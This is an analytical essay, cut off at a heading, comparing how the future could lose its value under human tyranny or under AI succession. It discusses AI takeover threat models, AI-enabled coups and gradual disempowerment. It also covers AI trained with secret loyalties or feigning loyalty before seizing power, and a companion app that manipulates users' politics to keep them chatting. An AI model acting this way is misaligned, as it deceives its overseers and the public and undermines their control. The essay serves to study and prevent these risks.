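# Catastrophic value failure under human control and under AI succession: how the risks compare

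## Human control, AI succession and the ways the future can lose its value

Catastrophic value failure is an outcome in which the aims or decisions governing the future lose most of the good it could have held, or leave something worse than nothing. It could happen while humans are in charge or after artificial intelligence (AI) has taken their place, whether they gave up power willingly or lost it. Comparing the two risks helps in deciding how much risk from AI to accept to escape human misrule, and how much risk of human misrule to accept to keep AI in check.

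In one possible future, a ruling group uses AI to read every message, watch every street and staff its police and army. Because it doesn't depend on soldiers and clerks who could desert it, as earlier dictators did, the group and its heirs rule for as long as there are people to rule. In another, AI systems displace humans altogether and spread through the galaxy, forever turning matter into something of no worth to anyone, such as paperclips in the stock example. This machine civilization contains no one who could suffer. The likelier of these futures could turn out to be the less bad one, in which case the choice between keeping power and handing it over depends on how much likelier and how much less bad it is.

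### Who is in charge

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that writers on AI often warn of "loss of control" without defining control. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The ability to change those goals when circumstances or opinions change also matters. Control also comes in levels. A government that lets AI run the electricity grid has given up control of the switches, but not of the country, provided it can still change what the grid is for.

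Human control here means that humans equipped with advanced AI keep the final say over how the future goes, even if AI does most of the sensing, planning and acting. The term does not specify which humans. Chin and colleagues stress that control is relative to whoever holds it, so one group can control a situation in which another has lost control. The surveillance dictatorship therefore counts as human control, even though almost no human in it controls anything.

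AI succession is a lasting transfer of power over the future from humans to AI systems. Humans might plan it or merely permit it, or AI might seize power. On the Vox podcast The Gray Area, Sean Illing and the writer Sigal Samuel discussed "AI successionism", a growing movement that regards AI as humanity's rightful successor. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an online essay, is more suspicious of such views, describing them as ideologies that relieve the discomfort of thinking about AI risk by presenting human replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the last two routes as scenarios held by people who expect humanity to lose control. Some imagine a single system that cooperates until it can strike, while others imagine humans gradually ceding control as AI replaces them in economic, political and social roles.

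A takeover is the seizure of decisive power, and either an AI or a small group of humans using AI could carry one out. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales uses "AI takeover" only for cases where AI systems themselves seize power and disempower humanity in doing so.

Human control and AI succession do not cover every possibility. Chin and colleagues point out that enough disruption alone can cause humans to lose control without any AI gaining it. That outcome fits poorly into a comparison of human and AI rule.

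### When AI gains power, do humans lose it?

Bales argues that treating power as a fixed stock, so that whatever AI gains, humans lose, confuses two ideas. Power-over is the ability to get others to do what they would not otherwise do. Power-to is the ability to do a broad range of things oneself. Bales calls illegitimate power-over domination, and domination always has a loser. But power-to can grow without anyone losing. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may grow rich, and the patients who recover can also do more than before.

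The usual reason for expecting AI to seek power is that money, energy and computing help with almost any goal. That is a reason to expect AI to seek power-to. The argument that humans must therefore lose out is invalid because its premise about AI concerns power-to, while its premise about losers concerns power-over.

Bales thinks there are better arguments, though they need further premises. An AI might want power over humans in order to use their labour or to stop them interfering. Its abilities would then have to fall in what he calls a Goldilocks zone, strong enough to coerce people but weak enough that their work or resistance still matters to it. Force would also have to serve it better than trade, which is far from obvious, since coerced humans may retaliate with whatever AI they still command. A second argument concerns resources and does not require such a zone. An AI that wants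 unlimited land and energy could take what humans need to live, even if it had no interest in humans themselves. Whether an AI would want this much depends largely on the scope of its goals. A system that aims to give sound advice on one stock trade within the next minute has little use for more resources, whereas one that aims to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, might find a use for any resource.

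Bales distinguishes three kinds of loss: domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement. Incapacitation is the loss of the capacity to build a flourishing life, with food, shelter, friendship and meaning. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the shape of civilization, and it comes closest to what AI succession means. He imagines humans who keep Earth and live there freely and comfortably, but are disenfranchised because AI systems use the rest of the Milky Way for a civilization of their own.

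The surveillance dictatorship reverses the pattern. Humanity as a species remains enfranchised, because Bales counts even the whims of a single human dictator as human influence over civilization, but nearly every person is dominated and many may also be incapacitated. An ordinary person might reasonably prefer the disenfranchised Earth. We therefore learn rather little about how good a future is from knowing whether humans or AIs hold power in it.

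Bales assumes that AI will acquire great power and will lack concern for human flourishing. He regards the case for the most radical disempowerment as speculative. He identifies the conditions that case depends on but does not show that they will be met.

### A scale for how good the future is

The standard way to compare uncertain futures is to calculate their expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

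Expected value = (probability₁ × value₁) + (probability₂ × value₂) + …

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) set out the scale for these values in *No Easy Eutopia*. A best feasible future, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, has a value of 1, and human extinction with no morally valuable successor has a value of 0. Gambles determine the values in between. For example, a future is worth 0.5 if having it for certain is as good as a fifty-fifty gamble between a best feasible future and extinction. A future's value on this scale is its share of attainable value.

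On a moral view where value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use, a civilization that fills half of the reachable galaxies with the best possible lives and leaves the rest barren achieves half of the possible value. If a pandemic kills every human and nothing of moral worth ever follows, the future has no value. A civilization that runs on the forced labour of trillions of miserable digital minds, with little happiness to offset their suffering, has negative value. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) discusses this kind of digital slavery as a suffering risk, meaning a future that contains far more suffering than all of history.

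People with different moral views disagree about how far below 0 the worst futures lie. In an illustrative table, Moorhouse and MacAskill put the worst feasible future at −1 on some views and at −10,000 on a view that limits how much good there can be but not how much harm. At −10,000, a one-in-ten-thousand chance of the worst future would cancel out the value of a guaranteed best future.

Moral views also differ on how much value a pleasant future has. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people at any time, with war and environmental destruction ended and hardly any suffering among animals or artificial beings. Views that cap the total of possible good might put this future at 0.8 of attainable value. A view on which value keeps growing with scale might put it at 0.0001, because almost all the galaxies go unused. A future can therefore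 achieve a low share of attainable value and still contain a great deal of good in absolute terms. A comment in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* notes that the joy and freedom in such a world would be entirely real.

If losing "most" of the value means falling below 0.5, the common-sense utopia counts as a catastrophic value failure on the demanding view and as a success on the others. Rewording the definition would not resolve this, because the disagreement is about ethics. The definition does exclude bad luck. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave the future at 0, but it would not count because nobody's aims or decisions would have caused the loss.

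The zero point also needs care. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement to the same essay series, notes that a future under misaligned AI, which pursues aims its makers did not intend, is very unlikely to be worth exactly zero, and so counts any future within 0.001 of zero as "near-0". It also considers that aliens might otherwise have settled our part of the universe and done something good with it, in which case an AI that filled the space with junk would be worse than extinction. To keep the arithmetic simple, Forethought suggests setting zero at takeover by AIs that spread, are not sentient and pursue a valueless goal, which puts the paperclip civilization at 0 by definition.

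In an example from *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), civilization has an 80% chance of avoiding extinction and similar catastrophes this century, and the future is worth 0.1 on average if it does. The expected value is 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08. Eliminating the risk would raise it to 0.10, as would leaving the risk unchanged and improving the surviving future from 0.1 to 0.125. The same arithmetic applies to AI succession, which should be compared with the expected value of human control, a figure that includes mediocre and terrible outcomes and may be far below 1.

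### Extinction, disempowerment and loss of value

Human extinction, permanent human disempowerment and the destruction of humanity's future potential can each occur without the others, though discussions of AI catastrophe often treat them as one event. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) separate biological extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which people may remain numerous and prosperous but can never regain meaningful influence. They also distinguish the disappearance of the human species from the destruction of its future potential, since successors might carry that potential on.

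Humans can go extinct without losing control of civilization and without the future losing much of its value. For example, the last generations of humans might choose to have no children and leave a plan for AI systems, which carry it out and live rich lives of their own. Bales allows that humanity would then, in a sense, still be directing civilization. If the successors' lives are as good as the best human ones, little value need be lost.

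Disempowerment would occur alone if, in the earlier case where humans live well on Earth while AI shapes the galaxy, the AI civilization were also splendid. That would not settle whether the arrangement is acceptable. Bales suggests that the answer may depend on when we ask, because AI rule could be just once many AI systems with moral standing exist and still be something we should avoid bringing about.

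Loss of value alone is perhaps the least intuitive of the three. It could happen in a world otherwise the same as the common-sense utopia, but where people own digital minds as they now own software. These minds vastly outnumber humans and, although they do not suffer, live much worse lives than they could. Humans are alive, free and fully in charge, yet Moorhouse and MacAskill think an error of this kind could lose most of the future's potential value.

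The *Better Futures* series uses a toy model to show how one flaw could greatly reduce the value of the future. In the model, that value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The factors average 0.5, but their product averages 1/32, about 0.03, because one low factor lowers the whole product. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a reply to the series, objects that such a model leaves out futures of negative value. This is true of the toy model, since positive factors cannot multiply to a negative number. But the scale of value itself does extend below zero, and any comparison that includes tyranny and cruelty needs that part of it.

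### Four failures

Stable tyranny, manipulated values and deliberate misuse of AI can all ruin a future under human control. The typical fear about AI succession is value-empty optimization, in which the future's resources are used to pursue a goal whose achievement has no moral worth.

| Failure | Who decides | What goes wrong | Do humans survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable tyranny | One person or a small group, with AI to enforce their rule | No force inside or outside can be expected to end the rule, and the rulers' aims govern everything | Yes, mostly as subjects |
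| Manipulated values | People in general, but others, or AI systems, have shaped what they want | People choose freely by their own lights, and choose things they would reject on clear reflection | Yes, and perhaps contentedly |
| Deliberate misuse of AI | Whoever commands a capable and obedient AI | The AI does as its user intends, and the intention is destructive or cruel | Depends on the act; extinction is possible |
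| Value-empty optimization | AI systems, after succession | Resources go to an aim with no moral worth | Perhaps not; survival would be incidental |

The table's rows roughly follow Grey and Segerie, who sort AI risks by who bears primary responsibility for the harm. They distinguish misuse by humans, misalignment (where the AI's own goals go wrong) and systemic risks that no single actor intends, and they warn that real cases will mix the three. The table's rows also overlap, since misuse of AI may be how a tyrant comes to power. Manipulated values are close to succession. Bales notes that AI systems could steer civilization indirectly by shaping what humans believe and prefer, and he declines to call that disenfranchisement but grants that it raises similar issues. AI succession need not lead to value-empty optimization, since AI rulers might pursue something worthwhile.

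### What the comparison needs

Comparing human control with AI succession requires knowing how likely each failure is, how bad it would be, how closely it is linked to the others, and whether anyone could reverse it. Likelihood and badness enter the expected-value calculation directly. They can also be used to calculate the succession threshold, the highest probability of value failure after AI succession at which succession still has a higher expected value than human control.

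Links between the failures complicate the comparison. If the same reckless race to build AI makes both tyranny and misaligned AI more likely, then the scenarios in which people most want to escape a tyrant are also those in which the available AI is least trustworthy. An average over all scenarios would mislead them by making that AI seem more trustworthy than it is.

The value lost to a failure depends partly on whether the failure can be reversed. A tyranny that collapses after two centuries is a horror for those who live under it, but if it leaves no lasting damage, it may remove very little of the value possible over millions of years. Permanence is hard to establish. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that neither a low estimated chance of recovery nor a failure to recover by a given date shows that recovery is impossible. Someone who calls a dictatorship or an AI regime permanent has to explain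 why every later attempt to undo it would fail.

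## Permanent tyranny under human rulers

Stable tyranny is rule by one person or a small group that no force at home or abroad is likely to end. Even rule by a benevolent dictator would count if no one could ever remove him, and nothing would protect his subjects if he changed his mind or left power to someone worse.

In *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar worries about a world in which a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future. Today's inequality of power, though vast, does not amount to this, because power is still spread widely by comparison. She points out that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, and that the three richest men own over $1 trillion between them while more than 800 million people live on less than $3 a day. But over two billion people live in electoral democracies, no company earns even 1% of world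 output, and no country earns much more than a quarter of it.

Ordinary autocracy, however brutal, does not count as permanent tyranny, because outsiders can still overthrow it. The Khmer Rouge had unchecked power within Cambodia and killed about a quarter of its people between 1975 and 1979, but then a Vietnamese invasion drove them from power.

### How long autocracies have lasted

*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz) catalogues the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. It defines a regime as the formal and informal rules that determine which interests the leadership group represents and whether those interests can restrain the dictator, so a regime can outlive its leader. Islamic extremists assassinated President Anwar Sadat of Egypt, hoping to end his secular regime, but Hosni Mubarak,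 a member of Sadat's inner circle, took over and the regime survived. When protests drove out the Shah of Iran in 1979, clerics replaced the monarchy with a theocracy, a new regime that was still autocratic.

About 45% of leadership changes in these countries ended the regime, and more than half of the regimes that broke down gave way to another autocracy. Fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy. The catalogue holds 4,587 country-years, or about 16 years per regime. The true average is longer because some regimes began before 1946 and others were still in power in 2010.

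How durable autocracy looks depends on what counts as its end. Geddes and colleagues calculate that treating every change of leader as a collapse underestimates the stability of autocracies by about 50%, while counting only transitions to democracy overestimates their survival by 100%. Replacing one autocracy with another may bring no relief to the people living under it, but it still matters for the long-term future because the new rulers usually want different things from the old ones.

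*Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) covers regimes from 1789 onward, including democracies, and records more than 1,900 of them in 197 states and territories. Between 1880 and the First World War, 1% to 5% of existing regimes broke down each year. In 1848, a year of revolutions across Europe, about 20% did. Djuve and colleagues use a low threshold for a new regime. They divide the Iranian monarchy at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and again at the coup of 1953, whereas Geddes and colleagues treat it as one regime from 1925 to 1979.

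Regimes also last far longer in some countries than in others. In *Are We On the Cusp of a Global Wave of Regime Change?*, Djuve, Knutsen and Wig contrast the Sultanate of Oman, which has survived for centuries, with Bolivia, where the average regime since independence in 1825 has lasted four and a half years.

If a regime faces the same probability p of collapse every year, its chance of lasting n years is (1 − p)ⁿ, so even a durable regime is far from permanent.

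| Yearly chance of collapse | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | practically zero |
| 1% | 37% | about 1 in 23,000 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

Real collapse rates vary by year and country, and a regime that has already lasted for centuries is probably more stable than average. But even at the lowest rate from the calm decades before 1914, almost no regime would survive a millennium. A tyranny would need a rate roughly a hundred times lower to have a good chance of lasting that long. Nothing in the historical record suggests that dictators can lower the rate that much by being more ruthless or more careful than their predecessors. The case for stable tyranny therefore has to be that AI would remove the causes of collapse.

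### What rulers have needed from other people

Coups and foreign interventions bring down roughly half of all regimes, according to Djuve and colleagues, and popular revolts only about 5%. In many other cases the people in charge guide the change themselves, as in Spain after Franco's death. Rulers who lose power against their will have therefore mostly lost it to armies, either foreign or their own. Leaders of military regimes lose power more often than other autocrats do, and when they are ousted, it is usually by fellow officers.

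*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) starts from the point that even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to administer and workers to produce, and any of them may refuse. Large projects have always needed many people who found the work at least tolerable. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, employed 130,000 people at its peak. If AI systems and robots could do all this work, and obeyed, a ruler would no longer have to persuade anyone, and strikes would not hurt him. He could even discard the allies who had helped him take power, the group that in the past was most likely to overthrow a ruler.

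Death and succession have also limited dictators. As a ruler ages, his subordinates begin to compete for his place, and a designated heir needs the backing of some faction, which can ask for a share of power in return. AI systems might keep enforcing a dead ruler's wishes. Even if they didn't, an heir who inherited an obedient army of machines would need to bargain with factions much less.

A third weakness is poor information. Officials who fear a ruler tell him what he wants to hear, so he may not learn of discontent until it is dangerous. His opponents also hide their views, so they can't tell how many others share them. Djuve and colleagues suggest that economic crises help to bring down regimes partly because they are sudden and public, which gives opponents a common signal to act. AI surveillance would help the ruler find opponents before any such signal came. Forethought adds that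 governments often have legal powers that they lack the staff to use, and that cheap AI labour would let leaders enforce the law selectively against their enemies. However, AI might still leave a ruler ill-informed, because if he relied on it for everything he knew, he would struggle to notice when it misled him.

Finally, foreign rivals have removed regimes that domestic opponents could not. Hadshar notes that if one country dominated the world, its regime would face no external threats. A large enough lead in AI might bring that about, but this is the hardest condition to meet, because the ruler must prevail over every other state as well as their own people.

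The historical data apply only partly to such a world. Djuve and colleagues find that regimes break down more often in poor countries, when growth is slow or negative, and where they mix democratic and autocratic features. A full autocracy with a booming AI economy would have none of these risk factors. But every regime they studied depended on human soldiers and workers, so the data cannot be used to estimate how rarely a regime without that dependence would collapse. Until AI does replace those people, the old rates remain the best guide, and they suggest that dictatorships will continue to fall.

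### How AI could help a small group seize power

A permanent tyrant must first gain power, which has been very hard in mature democracies. More than 200 coups succeeded worldwide between 1950 and 2010, but established democracies rarely see even an attempt. Forethought attributes this to soldiers' loyalty to democratic institutions and their expectation that their comrades are loyal too. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three risk factors that could make this protection fail. All three depend on AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as military research, strategy, persuasion and hacking. AI systems were well short of that in April 2025, when they wrote.

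The most straightforward route to permanent tyranny is an AI workforce loyal to one leader. This could happen without a plot, because a head of state is often the lawful commander of the armed forces and can reasonably argue that military AI should follow his orders. The designers may then tell the system to obey both the law and the commander without specifying which takes priority if they conflict. In wartime, or under the threat of war, they may have little time to consider the question. Human officers can refuse illegal orders, and Forethought regards their reluctance to obey such orders as one of the main historical checks on power. Replacing those officers with AI built to put obedience first would remove that check.

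AI systems could also have secret loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. Forethought thinks an executive at a leading AI company is most likely to be responsible, though an official or a foreign government might attempt the same thing. In 2025, developers could already train AI to deceive its users, but the deception was crude and easy to discover. It could become harder to discover if companies hand over so much of the work of building AI to AI itself that few humans are in a position to notice tampering, or if only the company with the best AI can check it properly. Detection methods will also improve, however, and nobody knows whether they will keep pace with the deception.

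The remaining factor is exclusive access to the strongest AI capabilities. If everyone had equally good AI strategists and security experts, would-be rulers would find it hard to gain an advantage. But as of April 2025, only three companies had ever held the top score on GPQA Diamond, a difficult test of scientific knowledge. Rising costs could reduce the number of competitors, the first company to automate its own research might pull far ahead, and a government might merge the leading projects for security reasons. Access could also narrow within a company until only a few senior people could use the strongest systems freely.

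Each of these makes the others more dangerous. For example, sole access to the best AI would make a hidden loyalty easier to create and harder for outsiders to find. None of them requires AI to be aligned. If AI only pretended to be loyal, a coup leader might win with its help and then rule briefly before it took power from him.

The argument is logically clear but untested. Two of the risk factors matter mainly if armies and governments replace people with AI on a large scale and design the lines of command badly. Forethought supports its case with hypothetical scenarios and general pressures such as military competition. These establish that an AI-enabled coup is possible and worth preventing, but not how often governments would make the mistakes that would allow one.

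### Power that concentrates without a coup

Hadshar argues in her own essay that economic forces and a decline in public understanding could concentrate power even if nobody staged a coup. She illustrates this with an invented company, Apex AI, which gains seats on a council that oversees all American AI development. By 2035 its AI systems draft most of the council's proposals, evaluate the alternatives and control what information reaches the other members. Its executives could seize control outright, but they don't need to, because every important decision already goes their way.

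Her economic argument starts with taxes. Democratic governments serve their citizens partly because productive citizens pay for the state. If AI companies supplied most of the revenue and few people's labour had much value, that incentive would disappear. Forethought compares this to the "resource curse", the tendency of governments that rely on oil or mineral revenue to become less accountable to the public. Elections might continue, but they would have little influence if change came too fast between them and lobbying were too effective.

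A single country or company could also outgrow the rest of the world. If a country began with a quarter of world output and grew by 30% a year while everyone else grew by 3%, it would produce 99% of the total after about 25 years. Hadshar calls the reasoning behind such projections naive and says that many complications make the outcome less likely. Other countries would presumably trade with the leader, copy its technology, or try to stop it long before then. She also considers whether the first country to exploit resources in space could hold them indefinitely, but is unsure that going first would bring this advantage.

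The argument also depends on what people know, because the public could resist a harmful concentration of power only if people saw it happening and could act together. Hadshar fears that companies and officials would hide what they were doing, that events would move too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow, and that the AI advisers people relied on would favour the companies that made them. She regards this as the least studied part of the problem. In 2025 she left open whether AI could persuade people much better than skilled humans can. A UK government study has since found AI more persuasive in conversation than expert canvassers, which weakens that doubt.

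Economic dominance alone, however, is not stable tyranny. A company with 99% of the world's wealth, millions of shareholders and a divided board would be alarming, but it would not be a tyranny. Hadshar accepts that tyranny would require the leading company or country to be highly centralised already, or someone to seize control of it later. Gradual economic concentration could therefore make a coup easier or almost unnecessary, but as a final step a small group would still have to free itself from everyone who could remove it.

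### What stands in the way

Rival states are probably the strongest obstacle. As Hadshar says, no institution today makes all the important decisions, so a group that captured one government would still be far from total control. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, proposes keeping power divided by spreading data centres and the essential parts of chip production across democratic countries, and by making sure that many parties have access to the best AI. But rivalry can also add to the danger, since fear of a foreign enemy is one of the most likely reasons for an army to automate in a hurry.

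Divisions among the powerful also help prevent tyranny. Nearly all politicians, executives and generals would lose if one of them took everything, and none can be sure of being the winner. Forethought hopes that they will therefore agree on safeguards in advance and keep one another in check. This works only while the ruler still needs them or has reason to fear them, so they would have to agree before AI could replace them. Mistrust of AI could also deter someone planning to seize power, since the AI systems might turn on him.

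AI systems that refused unlawful orders would restore something like the check that reluctant soldiers provide. Forethought recommends training AI to obey the law and to reject requests to help with a coup. More tentatively, it suggests forbidding fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens. It is hard to settle who should decide what the law means when, say, a president and a court disagree. If AI systems follow the intentions of whoever wrote their rules, the writers gain enormous power. If the systems defer to an appointed committee, the committee could stage the coup. People obey courts today partly because courts seldom abuse their position, and no army would back a supreme court that declared itself the government. If AI systems rely on their own judgement, they might accept a legal loophole that any sensible person would reject. Forethought recommends testing the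 rules and the systems on as many strange cases as possible, which would reduce the danger without settling who should have final authority. Humans also could not simply overrule an AI that refuses a president's orders, which will worry anyone who fears AI takeover.

Laws and contracts could limit what any one person controls. Governments could buy military AI from several independent suppliers, require more than one official to approve important orders, and let outside auditors look for hidden loyalties. A leader set on tyranny would try to abolish such rules, but Forethought argues that they would still help, because a government can't rewrite its contract with a supplier on its own and many potential tyrants are probably opportunists who would never try without an easy chance.

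Some safeguards reduce one danger but may increase another. Hadshar warns that stricter government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for executives to seize power but may make it easier for officials. Merging all frontier development into one national project would slow the race between companies and might protect the technology from theft, but it would also leave the state dependent on a single supplier whose work nobody else had the expertise to check. Forethought advises against such a project unless other risks make it necessary, in which case it recommends oversight by legislators, courts and preferably allied governments.

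Most of the effort in 2025 went into proposals of this kind. In April, Forethought judged that there were no agreed rules on legitimate uses of AI that would prevent coups, and that existing technical protections would be too easy to get around. In September, Hadshar knew of only a few dozen people working on AI-enabled power concentration and one public round of grants, worth $4 million, though more private money was available. In 2026 the number working on it full time was still perhaps a dozen. OpenAI's charter addresses the concentration of power, and Anthropic has since emphasised the problem too. These commitments are a useful standard to hold the companies to, but they rely first on the companies' executives, whom Forethought considers among the most likely people to stage a coup.

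## Manipulation and drift of human values

A future can fail under a tyrant who overrides what most people want, but it can also fail in a working democracy if something has changed what voters want for the worse. For example, companies that sell digital minds might also make the AI systems people talk to every day. If those systems taught people over fifty years that digital minds deserve no consideration, people might neglect the ones they own.

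### Telling manipulation from persuasion

Values are manipulated, in the sense used here, when people hold them because of a process that they would reject if they understood it.

Published definitions of manipulation mostly describe the manipulator's methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines manipulation as influencing people to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. It describes rational persuasion as using honest, rational arguments, so that people's new beliefs are authentically their own. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) adds that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the person examines it.

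It is hard to find one feature that all manipulation shares. Manipulators often hide what they are doing, but a chatbot that makes people feel guilty until they give to charity may do so openly. The chatbot bypasses its targets' reasoning, but *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that testimony does too. We often accept what a credible person tells us without thinking it through, and that is unlikely to be manipulation. Another definition, quoted in *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI* (2025), requires the manipulator to exploit a person's weaknesses intentionally and covertly. This excludes software that exploits them although nobody meant it to.

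Asking whether people would reject the process gives more sensible answers. A patient usually won't mind learning that she took her doctor's word for something, but a donor will probably object to learning that a chatbot tried several emotional appeals until one worked.

Ordinary moral change passes this test more often than one might expect, even though much of it involves little reasoning. Children absorb their parents' values, friends imitate one another, and some opinions become less common as the older people who hold them die. Most of us could learn all this about our own values and still keep them. A slaveholder in 1800 would have hated to hear that his grandchildren would be abolitionists, but he would have found it harder to say what was wrong with how they might come to that view, such as by listening to people who had escaped slavery.

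One weakness of the test is that the people applying it may already have changed. Someone whose values have shifted might approve of the process because it gave her those values. If we rely on her earlier judgment instead, she may reject the process because of her original prejudices. A process that she would accept both before and after the change is probably sound, and one that she would reject both times is not. If her two judgments differ, the test gives no clear answer.

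### A tutor, a companion app and a good argument

As a first example, suppose a ruler gives every child an AI tutor that teaches mathematics well but also teaches, for twelve years, that the ruler's family deserves to govern. This is manipulation under every definition if the ruler conceals the purpose. If he announces it, the influence is no longer covert, but the children cannot properly evaluate what the tutor tells them, and few would endorse the method if they later understood it.

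The companion app is a harder case. Its makers have no interest in politics, but they want users to keep chatting. The system learns that people with angrier political opinions stay longer, and its replies gradually make users angrier. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) raises the question of how to judge influence that no identifiable human intention explains. If manipulation requires intention, nobody has manipulated these users. Yet a user who learned that her views on immigration had changed because the change kept her chatting longer would see that this was no reason to hold them. Her values have therefore been manipulated, even though there is no manipulator. The company becomes a manipulator in the ordinary sense once it notices the effect and lets it continue.

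If an AI gives a whole population good arguments for a moral view and the population accepts them, this need not be manipulation, however fast or complete the change. Treating it as manipulation would rule out moral progress through any AI that reasons better than we do. But the arguments have to remain convincing once people know how the AI chose them, because an AI can mislead people by presenting only the true facts that favour one side. If it could have convinced the same people of the opposite just as easily, their agreement is poor evidence that the view is right.

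Manipulation matters to the comparison because it prevents people from examining why their values changed, and so removes a chance to notice mistakes. Either manipulation or sound persuasion could still leave a population with good or bad values.

### How persuasive AI is

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence on whether AI can change minds better than people can. Its four preregistered experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade.

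In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated the position again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The effect is the change in agreement compared with people who chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

To give the humans a good chance of winning, the researchers held a tournament among 1,154 members of the public to find the most persuasive tenth. They also recruited debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, let them choose the topics and paid them for about eight hours of research. The best persuaders in most groups could win up to £1,000.

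| Persuaders | Number | Points of agreement gained |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI | six models | about 12.9 |

No individual human did reliably better than the AI average. Among people who began by opposing the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. During coaching, debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. The coached debaters were still 4.1 points behind the AI when compared only with AI conversations in the same experiment.

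The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while a debater took about 90 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to similar message lengths and writing speeds, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

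Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied. This complicates the case of persuasion by good argument, because people can feel they have weighed the evidence when they have only received a lot of it.

The fourth experiment tested behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more than the comparison group, and those who talked to a professional canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

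These effects had faded when 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated the same positions again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on these people had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. The researchers did not preregister this follow-up, but it covers a longer period than earlier follow-ups of AI persuasion.

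A shift of 1.9 points in someone's opinion of a policy does not show that their values changed, because a new fact can change someone's mind about a tax without changing what they care about. Hackenburg and colleagues did not measure whether people became less concerned about freedom, animals or future generations. Their participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and the AI had instructions to persuade, whereas the companion app shifts its users' politics as a side effect.

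Nobody knows what repeated conversations would do. Ten would move someone by 19 points if each had a lasting effect of 1.9 points and the effects simply added up, but by little more than 1.9 points if each mostly renewed the effect of the last. In ordinary life people would also hear from friends, opponents and rival AIs. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap persuasion might help small charities compete with richer rivals, but warn that AI suppliers could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

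The experiments therefore show that AI can win a short argument against skilled people. Whether a society that talks to AI every day would gradually acquire different values is still an open question, and the case that it would depends on an argument about institutions.

### How humans could lose influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humans could lose control of the future even if no AI ever tried to take it. According to the paper, economies, governments and cultures serve human interests fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work and thought, so they cannot neglect people too badly without harming themselves. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society has had it. If AI did the work better and more cheaply, the dependence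 would end, and deliberate control would weaken too.

Firms that replaced people with AI would outcompete firms that did not. As wages fell, people would have less money and so less influence over what the economy produced. Where markets already reward things that are bad for people, AI would pursue those rewards more efficiently. At first humanity might suffer only relative disempowerment, in which people control a shrinking share of the economy while growing richer. Absolute disempowerment would come later, if people could no longer get even what they needed to live.

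Of the argument's three parts, only the one about culture deals directly with values. AI would produce more of the stories, music and opinions that people encounter, and provide more of their companionship. Culture also forms the preferences by which people judge it. *Memetic Capture* (2026) calls this the reflexivity problem, because a cultural shift caused by AI would look like a change in what people want, and they might never feel that they had lost anything. Elections, consumer boycotts and public consultations would then do little good, since they rely on people noticing and objecting.

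Governments would lose the incentive Hadshar describes to serve the citizens who pay for them. AI might also draft, interpret and carry out most of the law. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that humans could keep their formal authority after losing effective influence. This could happen through gradual institutional change, without a disaster to alert people.

Changes in the economy, the state and culture also reinforce one another. Companies that profited from replacing workers would spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising, which would make it easier to replace more workers. In *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit complains that critics solve the problem in one system by relying on another. Someone who studies the economy expects the state to tax and redistribute, while someone who studies the state expects culture to hold it accountable. Each answer is reasonable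 on its own, but all these systems would be losing their need for humans at the same time.

The argument is a chain of plausible mechanisms and includes no measurements of their strength. It also assumes that AI will continue to progress without interruption, an assumption that *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) observes in gradual scenarios generally.

### Objections to the gradual account

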